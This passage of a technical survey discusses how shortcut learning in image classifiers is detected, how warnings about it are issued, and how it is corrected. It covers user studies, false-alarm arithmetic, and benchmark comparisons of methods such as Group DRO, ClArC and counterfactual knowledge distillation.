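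Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people online, all native English speakers with some programming experience. They didn't need to know anything about machine learning. They reviewed one class each from Waterbirds and a set of celebrity faces, and spent an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. For the birds, many typed "forest" or "trees", and for blond people, many typed "men". Some also found that the model often missed "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" hair, which the researchers had not known. Others typed vague phrases such as "birds" or "people".

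To measure how useful the phrases were, the researchers retrained the classifier with each one. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

| Information used in training | Waterbirds | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.4% | 31.1% |
| Labels only, classes weighted equally | 48.6% | 65.8% |
| Each person's best phrase, on average | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| The best phrase from anyone | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| Group labels for every training picture (Group DRO) | 81.3% | 89.2% |

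A few minutes of a layperson's time can thus help nearly as much as labelling the background of every picture. But the results in the two rows for phrases are optimistic, because the researchers picked each person's best phrase after seeing the results. A developer without group labels would have to rely on the error score to choose one. Participants also read on the page that the model fails, so the study does not show that they would have suspected the failure on their own.

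The researchers used the page themselves on ImageNet and described 31 failures. For example, the model recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed them on cars. Its average accuracy on pictures that matched these descriptions was 21.1 percent. An automatic method that extracts keywords from captions found less serious failures, with an average accuracy of 45.2 percent. It also often suggested words close to the label, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep.

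Users can learn from a phrase like "sofa" where to expect mistakes, but not that the network relies on green. The developer still needs edited photographs to identify the cue that causes the failure. Clarify also can't help with failures that are hard to put into words, or with specialised images that CLIP handles poorly.

### Letting a language model read the heatmap

In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) present a method in which an expert and the system communicate in words. The expert writes a short description of each class. A program then computes a heatmap for a picture and divides the picture into regions based on where the positive contributions are concentrated. A vision-language model, the "Critic", receives the picture, the regions and the description, and writes an argument about whether each region is relevant to the class.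 A second model, the "Judge", converts each argument into a yes-or-no verdict. The expert can read the arguments and steer the Judge by giving it examples of correct verdicts.

For a photo of a dog on a lawn, the Critic might write that one region shows grass, which is not part of a dog. Users can act on this more easily than on a bright patch in a heatmap, but it still doesn't show whether the classifier is responding to the grass or just to the color green.

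The researchers tested this on images of skin lesions with coloured bandages and on knee X-rays, where 50 percent of the healthy knees but only 2.5 percent of the arthritic ones had a hospital tag. Eighteen people with a background in data science and familiarity with medical imaging answered 26 questions. They agreed with the system's choice of irrelevant regions in 88 percent of cases and with the Critic's arguments in 87 percent.

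The accuracy of the verdicts depended heavily on the language model. On the knee images, GPT-5's verdicts were 100 percent accurate, GPT-4o's were 87 percent accurate, and the small GPT-4o-mini's were only 42 percent accurate. All three models are old now, so the quality of the verdicts is probably no longer the main obstacle.

People might not discover a shortcut this way, even when agreement is high. For the skin lesions, the Critic marked regions outside the lesion as irrelevant whether or not they contained a bandage. This sensibly protects the lesion during retraining, but a doctor wouldn't learn from it to watch out for bandages. The method also works only if the intended feature and the cue occupy different parts of the picture, so a colour cast would be a problem.

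Among the training pictures on which the network was most confident, 56 percent of the knees had a tag, compared with 25 percent in a random selection. Any reviewer could look at a network's most confident answers to see the cue, and at its mistakes to see what happens without it.

### Searching beyond the developer's own pictures

A reviewer can learn little from ten pictures of indoor dogs. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that searches five billion web images instead. The tester types a description, such as "a cat in a garden", and marks whether the vision model's answers are right. The next search favours pictures similar to the failures, and a language model suggests further descriptions to try. An outside auditor can use this method too, because it requires only the vision model's answers.

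Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field used the tool in rounds of 15 to 20 minutes. They found nearly twice as many failures as with a plain search that didn't adapt to their findings. Twelve found at least two distinct kinds of failure, compared with one person using the plain search. They discovered, for example, that a strong ImageNet classifier tended to label images of kitchen countertops "microwave".

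Other interfaces require even less input from the reviewer. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), the reviewer sees an original picture next to a counterfactual version and decides whether to keep the new one for retraining. In the user study of *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, six people marked concepts as spurious. Simply deleting those concepts raised one classifier's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.9 to 74.4 percent, but lowered the other's from 25.8 to 13.9 percent. A warning to a developer should therefore not recommend deleting a concept without testing the result.

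### How many warnings are false

Suppose a developer checks 100 pairs of a class and a cue, such as "dog" and green backgrounds or "cat" and cushions. The network really uses 5 of them. The check detects 80 percent of real shortcuts and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of the other pairs:

real shortcuts flagged = 5 × 0.80 = 4

false alarms = 95 × 0.10 = 9.5

If 5 of 100 pairs are real shortcuts, the check gives an average of 13.5 warnings, and only 4 of them, or 30 percent, are correct. The other 9.5 are false alarms. They outnumber the correct warnings, even though the check is right about most pairs, because 95 of the pairs are not shortcuts and any of them could cause a false alarm. If only one of the 100 pairs were a real shortcut, about 7 percent of the warnings would be correct.

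The developer can test each warning by adding the cue to pictures or removing it, while controlling for the effects of the editing itself. Suppose this test confirms 90 percent of the real shortcuts and 5 percent of the false alarms.

| Procedure | Real shortcuts reported | False alarms reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Editing test on all 100 pairs | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% |
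| First check, then editing test | 3.6 | 0.5 | 88% |

Using both makes the warnings far more reliable and takes about 14 editing tests instead of 100. A follow-up test can also be small if the effect is large. With 20 cats instead of 500, the green lawn would still change about 17 answers, and the other living room would change about one.

The 88 percent figure depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. If the first test reacted to the brightness of lawns and the edited lawns were brighter too, the second test would repeat the error. Adding the second test also raises the average number of real shortcuts missed from 1 to 1.4 of the 5.

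There is evidence that people need such a follow-up. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 people looked at 40 groups of pictures in which an object detector had made many mistakes. They wrote 180 hypotheses about where it failed, and the researchers checked each one on up to 40 pictures that matched it. Groups from two automatic methods led to correct hypotheses more often than random mistakes did. But a hypothesis that fitted most pictures in its group was not significantly more likely to be correct. Even if all the misclassified dogs in a group are on sofas, the detector may still recognise most other dogs on sofas. Different people also often drew different conclusions from the same group.

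An alarm about an unexpected cue may be correct. SpRAy picked out a black bar in Delzer and Bender's tissue images that occurred in only one of the two classes in their sample, so the bar was spuriously correlated with class and deserved its own test.

### Warning about a single prediction

Once the model is in use, the warning has to appear next to the right pictures. If the cue is known, a second program can look for it and show the warning whenever the model answers "dog" and the background is green. Its value then depends on the user's photographs. Suppose the network labels every dog on a lawn "dog", along with 86 percent of the cats on lawns:

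| User's photographs on lawns | Warnings | Warnings where the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 490 dogs, 10 cats | about 499 | about 9 (2%) |
| 100 dogs, 100 cats | 186 | 86 (46%) |

The first user would soon stop reading the warnings, while the second would find a mistake behind almost every other one.

When nobody has identified the cue, a program can look for unusual reasoning instead. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, use LRP to calculate how much each concept inside the network contributes to a prediction. They do this for all training pictures of a class and fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the results. The centre of each distribution is a prototype, which represents one typical way of recognising the class. For a new prediction with contributions ν and nearest prototype μ, the program calculates

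difference = ν − μ

and how likely ν is under the fitted distributions. If it is unlikely, the program can issue a warning and list the concepts that the network used more or less than usual. In the researchers' example of a flamingo, water contributed 4.3 percent instead of the usual 2.3, and the colour red 1.3 percent instead of 4.3.

For the network from the section on heatmaps, grass adds 6 points to the "dog" score of a typical dog photo and the dog adds 2, so grass contributes 75 percent of the score and the dog 25 percent. In a photo of a cat on a lawn, grass contributes the whole score, so the program would warn the user that less of the score than usual came from a dog. With the pure green rule, however, grass contributes 100 percent in both photos, so the program would not warn the user.

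Dreyer and colleagues found that the most characteristic concept for ImageNet's "carton" class was a Chinese watermark. A prediction based on the watermark therefore looks normal when compared with the class prototype, so a developer has to inspect the prototypes for such shortcuts before release.

The researchers tested how well the method recognises pictures that don't belong to a class. When the pictures from outside the class came from closely related classes, such as other cats, the method ranked them as more unusual than members 71 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the network. With bird species classifiers and pictures from unrelated collections, it did so 98 percent of the time on average, compared with 92 percent for a method that uses only the classifier's confidence. On two other datasets, an existing method did slightly better. None of these figures measures how often a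 warning would reveal a shortcut.

Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, compare the classifier with a second model. For each class they train a small model on the classifier's internal activations and gradients to predict whether the classifier has made a mistake. They assume that the features this model relies on are robust, meaning that they belong to the object itself. The program draws one heatmap of these features and an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap of what the classifier used, and flags the picture if the two differ by more than a set amount. (Disagreement between two heads trained to differ could trigger a similar warning.)

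In the researchers' examples, the classifier recognised racquets by the tennis court and trains by the tracks. But the method flagged roughly 35 to 40 percent of the pictures in each of three test sets, and the researchers did not measure how many of the flagged pictures involved real shortcuts. They intended the flags for developers, who can confirm one shortcut and then deal with many similar pictures at once. A user who saw warnings on more than a third of pictures would probably ignore them all.

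The second models predicted the classifier's mistakes with an average accuracy of 95 to almost 100 percent, but this doesn't show that they relied on the object to do so. Dammu and Shah acknowledge that if a shortcut has no counterexamples in the data, the second model may also treat it as a robust feature. If all 500 dogs were on grass, both heatmaps could highlight the grass and match.

### Who should see which warning

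Developers can see unconfirmed warnings, since they need only run a test to check each one. Auditors need the confirmed warnings, along with the test pictures and controls, so they can repeat the tests. Users should see only confirmed warnings that apply to their own photographs and that they can act on.

Sometimes a warning should come before anyone uses the model. The veterinary practice takes all its photographs indoors, so the warning about green backgrounds would never appear there. Before it buys the model, the practice needs a statement that nobody has shown the model to work on photographs of dogs indoors.

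### When no warning appears

People may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the answer is right. In Cabrera and colleagues' study, people who saw notices on some items tended to rely more on the AI for the others, although this difference was not significant in the bird task. The extra reliance did no harm, because the AI was right about 95 percent of those items. If the AI used an undiscovered shortcut, the same trust would lead people to accept its mistakes.

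After the first check, 86.5 of the 100 pairs have no warning, and on average one of these is a real shortcut. The check has a 33 percent chance (0.8 to the fifth power) of detecting all five real shortcuts, so there is a 67 percent chance that it misses at least one. Adding the editing test raises the chance of missing at least one to 81 percent. These figures cover only the cues that somebody thought to include in the 100 pairs.

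Even a known cue can go unnoticed in a particular picture. The concept filter in *S²COPE* found 83.4 percent of the images with a patch or similar mark, so a warning based on it would be missing from about one such image in six. Instead of showing nothing or a green tick, the screen could say "No known problem detected" and link to a list of what the developer tested:

| Cue | Result |
|---|---|
| Green background | Often changes "cat" to "dog" |
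| Date stamp | No effect found in 500 edited photographs |
| Indoor background | Not tested on dogs |
| Camera and compression | Not tested |

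## Correcting the model and checking the correction

A developer who has confirmed that a network uses green backgrounds does not always have to correct it. The decision depends on whether the link between background and animal will hold where people use the model.

Suppose the uncorrected network correctly classifies 99 percent of photographs that follow the link and 40 percent of those that break it, while a corrected network correctly classifies 94 percent of each group.

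| Where people use the model | Photographs that break the link | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same parks and living rooms | 2% | 97.8% | 94% |
| Break-even point | 8.5% | 94% | 94% |
| The veterinary practice (60 dogs and 40 cats, all indoors) | 60% | 63.6% | 94% |

The developer can estimate the share by labelling a few hundred photographs from the place of use and cross-tabulating them. If one kind of mistake is much worse than another, as with a missed melanoma, correcting the model may be worthwhile even below the break-even point.

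Context can also be legitimate evidence. The ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions reflect their judgement, so a model that sorts images after a consultation could reasonably use them. A model in an app for people who have not seen a doctor could not rely on them, because the users' photos would not have these marks.

The follicle images are a harder case because follicles do grow as they mature. The classifier counts follicles of each type to help test whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats' offspring. If a chemical made follicles smaller without delaying their development, a classifier that relied on size would miscount them.

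### What removing a cue can cost

Removing a cue can lower accuracy even if the intended features fully determine the label, as Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed. In their smallest example, the model has to predict a number y from two intended features, and the spurious cue s is a mixture of the same two:

y = 2z<sub>1</sub> + 2z<sub>2</sub>

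s = z<sub>1</sub> + αz<sub>2</sub>

The only training example has z<sub>1</sub> = 1, z<sub>2</sub> = 0, s = 1 and y = 2, so it can't show how y depends on z<sub>2</sub>. Among the rules that fit, training picks the one with the smallest weights. Without the cue s, that rule is 2z<sub>1</sub>, which ignores z<sub>2</sub>. With the cue, it is z<sub>1</sub> + s, which equals 2z<sub>1</sub> + αz<sub>2</sub>. The cue compensates for the missing data if α is close to 2, but makes the predictions worse if α is −2.

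They also trained a small network on 1,000 photographs of celebrities to recognise lipstick. One version received an extra input indicating whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with the earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
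| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Much of this loss of accuracy was avoidable. Khani and Liang used the first network to label 50,000 more photographs, then used those labels to help train a network without the earrings input. The resulting network was right on 83.2 percent of photographs overall and 58.7 percent of those of people with only earrings.

### What each correction needs

| Correction | What the developer needs | What it changes |
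|---|---|---|
| New or edited counterexamples | The name of the cue and a way to change it alone | The training data |
| Deep feature reweighting | Group labels for a small set of pictures | The last layer |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training pictures | How much each group counts |
| ClArC | Pictures of one class with and without the cue | The activations or the loss |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | A generator of counterfactual images and someone who knows the task | The training data |

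**Counterexamples.** To balance the thousand photographs, the developer would need 480 more of dogs indoors and 480 more of cats on grass. Editing the existing photographs takes less work, but the result depends on the quality of the edits. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) used the bird masks to replace the backgrounds in Waterbirds exactly, and worst-group accuracy rose from 74.1 to 94.0 percent. With edits from an image generator, accuracy on the worst group reached only 80.0 percent. Across the benchmarks where Alavi could verify the generated edits, only 14 to 43 percent of those that passed an automatic check had actually changed the background.

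An edit can also alter the animal while the label stays the same. Alavi tested this on bird pictures with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Editing the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 percent. When 5 percent of the edits also swapped in a bird of the other class, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4 percent, lower than with no correction. A person should therefore check a random sample of the edits before training.

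*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) proposed deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a network on a small set of images where the spurious correlation does not hold. This suits a network that can recognise an animal but gives the background too much weight.

The two-number model of green and shape shows why equal groups help. Partway through training, its weights were 0.35 for green and 0.06 for shape. It gave the wrong label a probability of 0.03 when green pointed to the correct label and 0.97 when it didn't. If all groups are the same size, the next pushes are:

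push on green's weight = 10 × (0.5 × 0.03 − 0.5 × 0.97) = −4.7

push on shape's weight = 1 × (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.97) = 0.5

The weight on green now falls, and the push on shape is as strong as it was at the start of training. But if the network has memorised the balanced pictures, it gives the wrong label a probability near 0 for all of them, and both pushes almost disappear. So the balanced set should contain only pictures the network has not trained on.

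Retraining only the last layer also fails if that layer receives too little information about the animal. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy by using features from all layers. Alavi trained a network from scratch on small pictures of cats and dogs with four added cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Worst-group accuracy was 19.0 percent after retraining the last layer on edited pictures, and 71.3 percent after retraining the whole network. With a pretrained network on the bird pictures, the figures were 95.7 and 98.2 percent.

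**Group DRO.** This method, from Sagawa and colleagues, replaces the average loss with a weighted sum over the groups:

total loss = Σ<sub>g</sub> w<sub>g</sub> × (loss of group g + C / √n<sub>g</sub>)

The weight w<sub>g</sub> grows for groups that have had high losses, and n<sub>g</sub> is the number of pictures in the group. In a training set of 800 with our proportions, each majority group has 392 pictures and each minority group has 8, so the added term is seven times as large for the minority groups. A network can still bring a minority group's training loss to zero by memorising its eight pictures. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also penalise large network weights and stop training early.

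**ClArC.** Class artifact compensation uses a concept vector v for the cue, scaled to length 1. The projective version adds a step between two layers that changes the activations a of every picture:

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

Here z is the average activation for pictures without the cue. The step replaces an activation's component along v with z's component along v.

In the two-unit layer described earlier, a green background sets the first unit to 4 and a dog sets the second to 3. The average for dogs indoors is z = (0, 3). The correct vector for green is (1, 0). Most of the photographs with grass also show dogs, and the vector computed from all the photographs was about (0.8, 0.6).

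| Picture | Activations | Projected with (1, 0) | Projected with (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (4, 3) | (0, 3) | (1.44, 1.08) |
| Dog indoors | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Cat on grass | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (2.88, −0.84) |
| Cat indoors | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.44, 1.08) |

The correct vector removes the background and keeps the animal. With the other vector, a dog on grass and a cat indoors have identical activations, so no later layer can distinguish them. Even with the correct vector, the green rule would label every picture "cat" until the developer retrained the later layers.

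A second version, RR-ClArC, leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × (derivative of the output along v)²

The developer can limit this penalty to certain classes, whereas the projection removes a cue for every class. Limiting the penalty helps when a cue is a shortcut for one class but legitimate evidence for another.

Both versions require choosing a layer. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) compared pictures with and without a cue and swapped the activations at the cue's location, one layer at a time. In early layers, the swap undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction. By the later layers, the effect had spread elsewhere, and the swap changed little. They warn that a correction at a fixed late layer may alter the output without removing the model's dependence on the cue.

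**Counterfactual knowledge distillation.** This method, CFKD for short, needs no labels for the cue:

1. For each training picture, a generator makes a counterfactual image that changes the network's answer.
2. A teacher, who may be a person or a reference model, judges whether the animal itself has changed.
3. If a dog's lawn has turned into a carpet but the dog is still a dog, the picture joins the training data with the label "dog".
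4. The developer retrains the network and can repeat the process.

A network that relies on grass thus produces the missing pictures of dogs indoors. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* reports that CFKD works even when the minority groups are empty, while the other methods it compares cannot be used in that case. The teacher's knowledge is essential, since the network did no better than chance when the teacher answered at random. Average group accuracy rose from 55.3 to 78.7 percent for a network trained from scratch, but only from 70.6 to 75.2 percent for one built on UNI, a large pretrained model for tissue images.

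### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender applied five corrections to the same faulty networks. The table shows average group accuracy in percent. The "one-sided" versions have only one minority group. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for true group labels and the second is for SpRAy's labels. SpRAy's labels were usable in only five of the nine cases.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
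|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, one-sided | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, one-sided | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
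| Blond, one-sided | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, one-sided | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD ranked first in six of the nine cases. It did not help on the one-sided Camelyon17 data, and the researchers could not determine why, partly because judging an altered tissue image takes expert knowledge. It also needed the most resources to run of the methods compared.

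The other four methods depended on the group labels. Replacing the true labels with those from SpRAy lowered the result in 14 of 20 comparisons, by up to 11.7 points, and raised it in five.

The comparison put deep feature reweighting at a disadvantage. In all cases but the follicles, its balanced set had only 32 images, eight per group. These came from the training data, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, so there was almost no loss to learn from. With 372 follicle images, the method came second. It also did well in Alavi's tests on the larger Waterbirds dataset, where its worst-group accuracy was 92.2 percent, against 86.3 for Group DRO.

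CFKD had its own advantage because its teacher was a model trained on data with equal-sized groups. Anyone could be the teacher for images of cats and dogs, but tissue samples would require a pathologist. Bender also co-invented CFKD.

Small differences in the table probably mean little. In the 2025 paper on CFKD, by an overlapping team, deep feature reweighting scored 71.9 percent on Camelyon17, compared with 63.2 percent in the table, although the uncorrected network scored 55.3 percent in both. Average accuracy can also be good when accuracy on one group is poor. After CFKD, the worst-group accuracy was 51.2 percent on Smiling and 45.9 percent on Camelyon17.

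### When another shortcut takes over

Correcting one shortcut can increase a network's reliance on others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car.

This can happen because the network gives the remaining cue more weight. In an example by Khani and Liang, two spurious cues each had a weight of 2/3, and removing one raised the other's weight to 1.

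But the model can get worse on a group even if no weight increases. Suppose a shelter's logo appears on most of the cat photographs, and the network adds three contributions to get a "dog" score. The shape of a dog adds 2 points. A green background adds 3 and any other background subtracts 3. A missing logo adds 2.5 and a visible one subtracts 2.5.

| Photograph of a dog | Score before | Score once green no longer counts |
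|---|---|---|
| On grass, no logo | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Indoors, no logo | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| On grass, with logo | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Indoors, with logo | −3.5 | −0.5 |

Before the correction, the network correctly labelled images of dogs on grass with a logo, because the grass outweighed the logo. It now labels them "cat". Even so, the lowest score has risen from −3.5 to −0.5. Alavi proved that, for simple linear models, correcting further cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy in other groups.

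The bird pictures with a watermark followed this pattern. Correcting for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on pictures with only a misleading watermark, and correcting for the watermark lowered it from 91.9 to 86.2 percent on pictures with only a misleading background. Worst-group accuracy rose each time, and reached 98.2 percent when Alavi corrected for both.

For the cat and dog pictures, Alavi raised the number of cues to eight and corrected for four. Accuracy then fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures in which only the four uncorrected cues were misleading. When there are several cues, a test that counts changed answers, like the spurious score, can also miss them, because the remaining cues can keep the answer the same when the tester alters one. In three of five runs, that kind of test found none of the eight cues, while measuring the change in the network's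 score found all of them.

### Testing on pictures that played no part in the correction

Validation pictures share the bias of the training data, and the few exceptions sometimes led Delzer and Bender to choose the wrong corrected network. For the one-sided Blond data, the validation score was highest with the projection after the first layer, but the test score was highest with it after the sixth. On the follicles, the chosen version of projective ClArC scored 76.6 percent in the test, while a version that differed only in the type of concept vector would have scored 81.1 percent.

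CFKD's measure, feedback accuracy, needs no group labels. It is the share of counterfactual images, made from validation pictures, in which the teacher agrees that the animal has changed. If 150 of 200 "cats" made from dog pictures still show a dog, the feedback accuracy is 25 percent, and the network is still mostly using features other than the animal.

For the final test, the developer needs new pictures that cover every combination of cues. Three cues, such as grass, a logo and a date stamp, give eight combinations each for dogs and cats, or 16 groups, which takes 1,600 photographs at 100 per group. Editing 100 dog and 100 cat photographs into all eight versions is less work. But if the correction also used edited pictures, the network may have learned to ignore the cues only in pictures edited that way, so at least the dogs indoors and the cats on grass should be real photographs.
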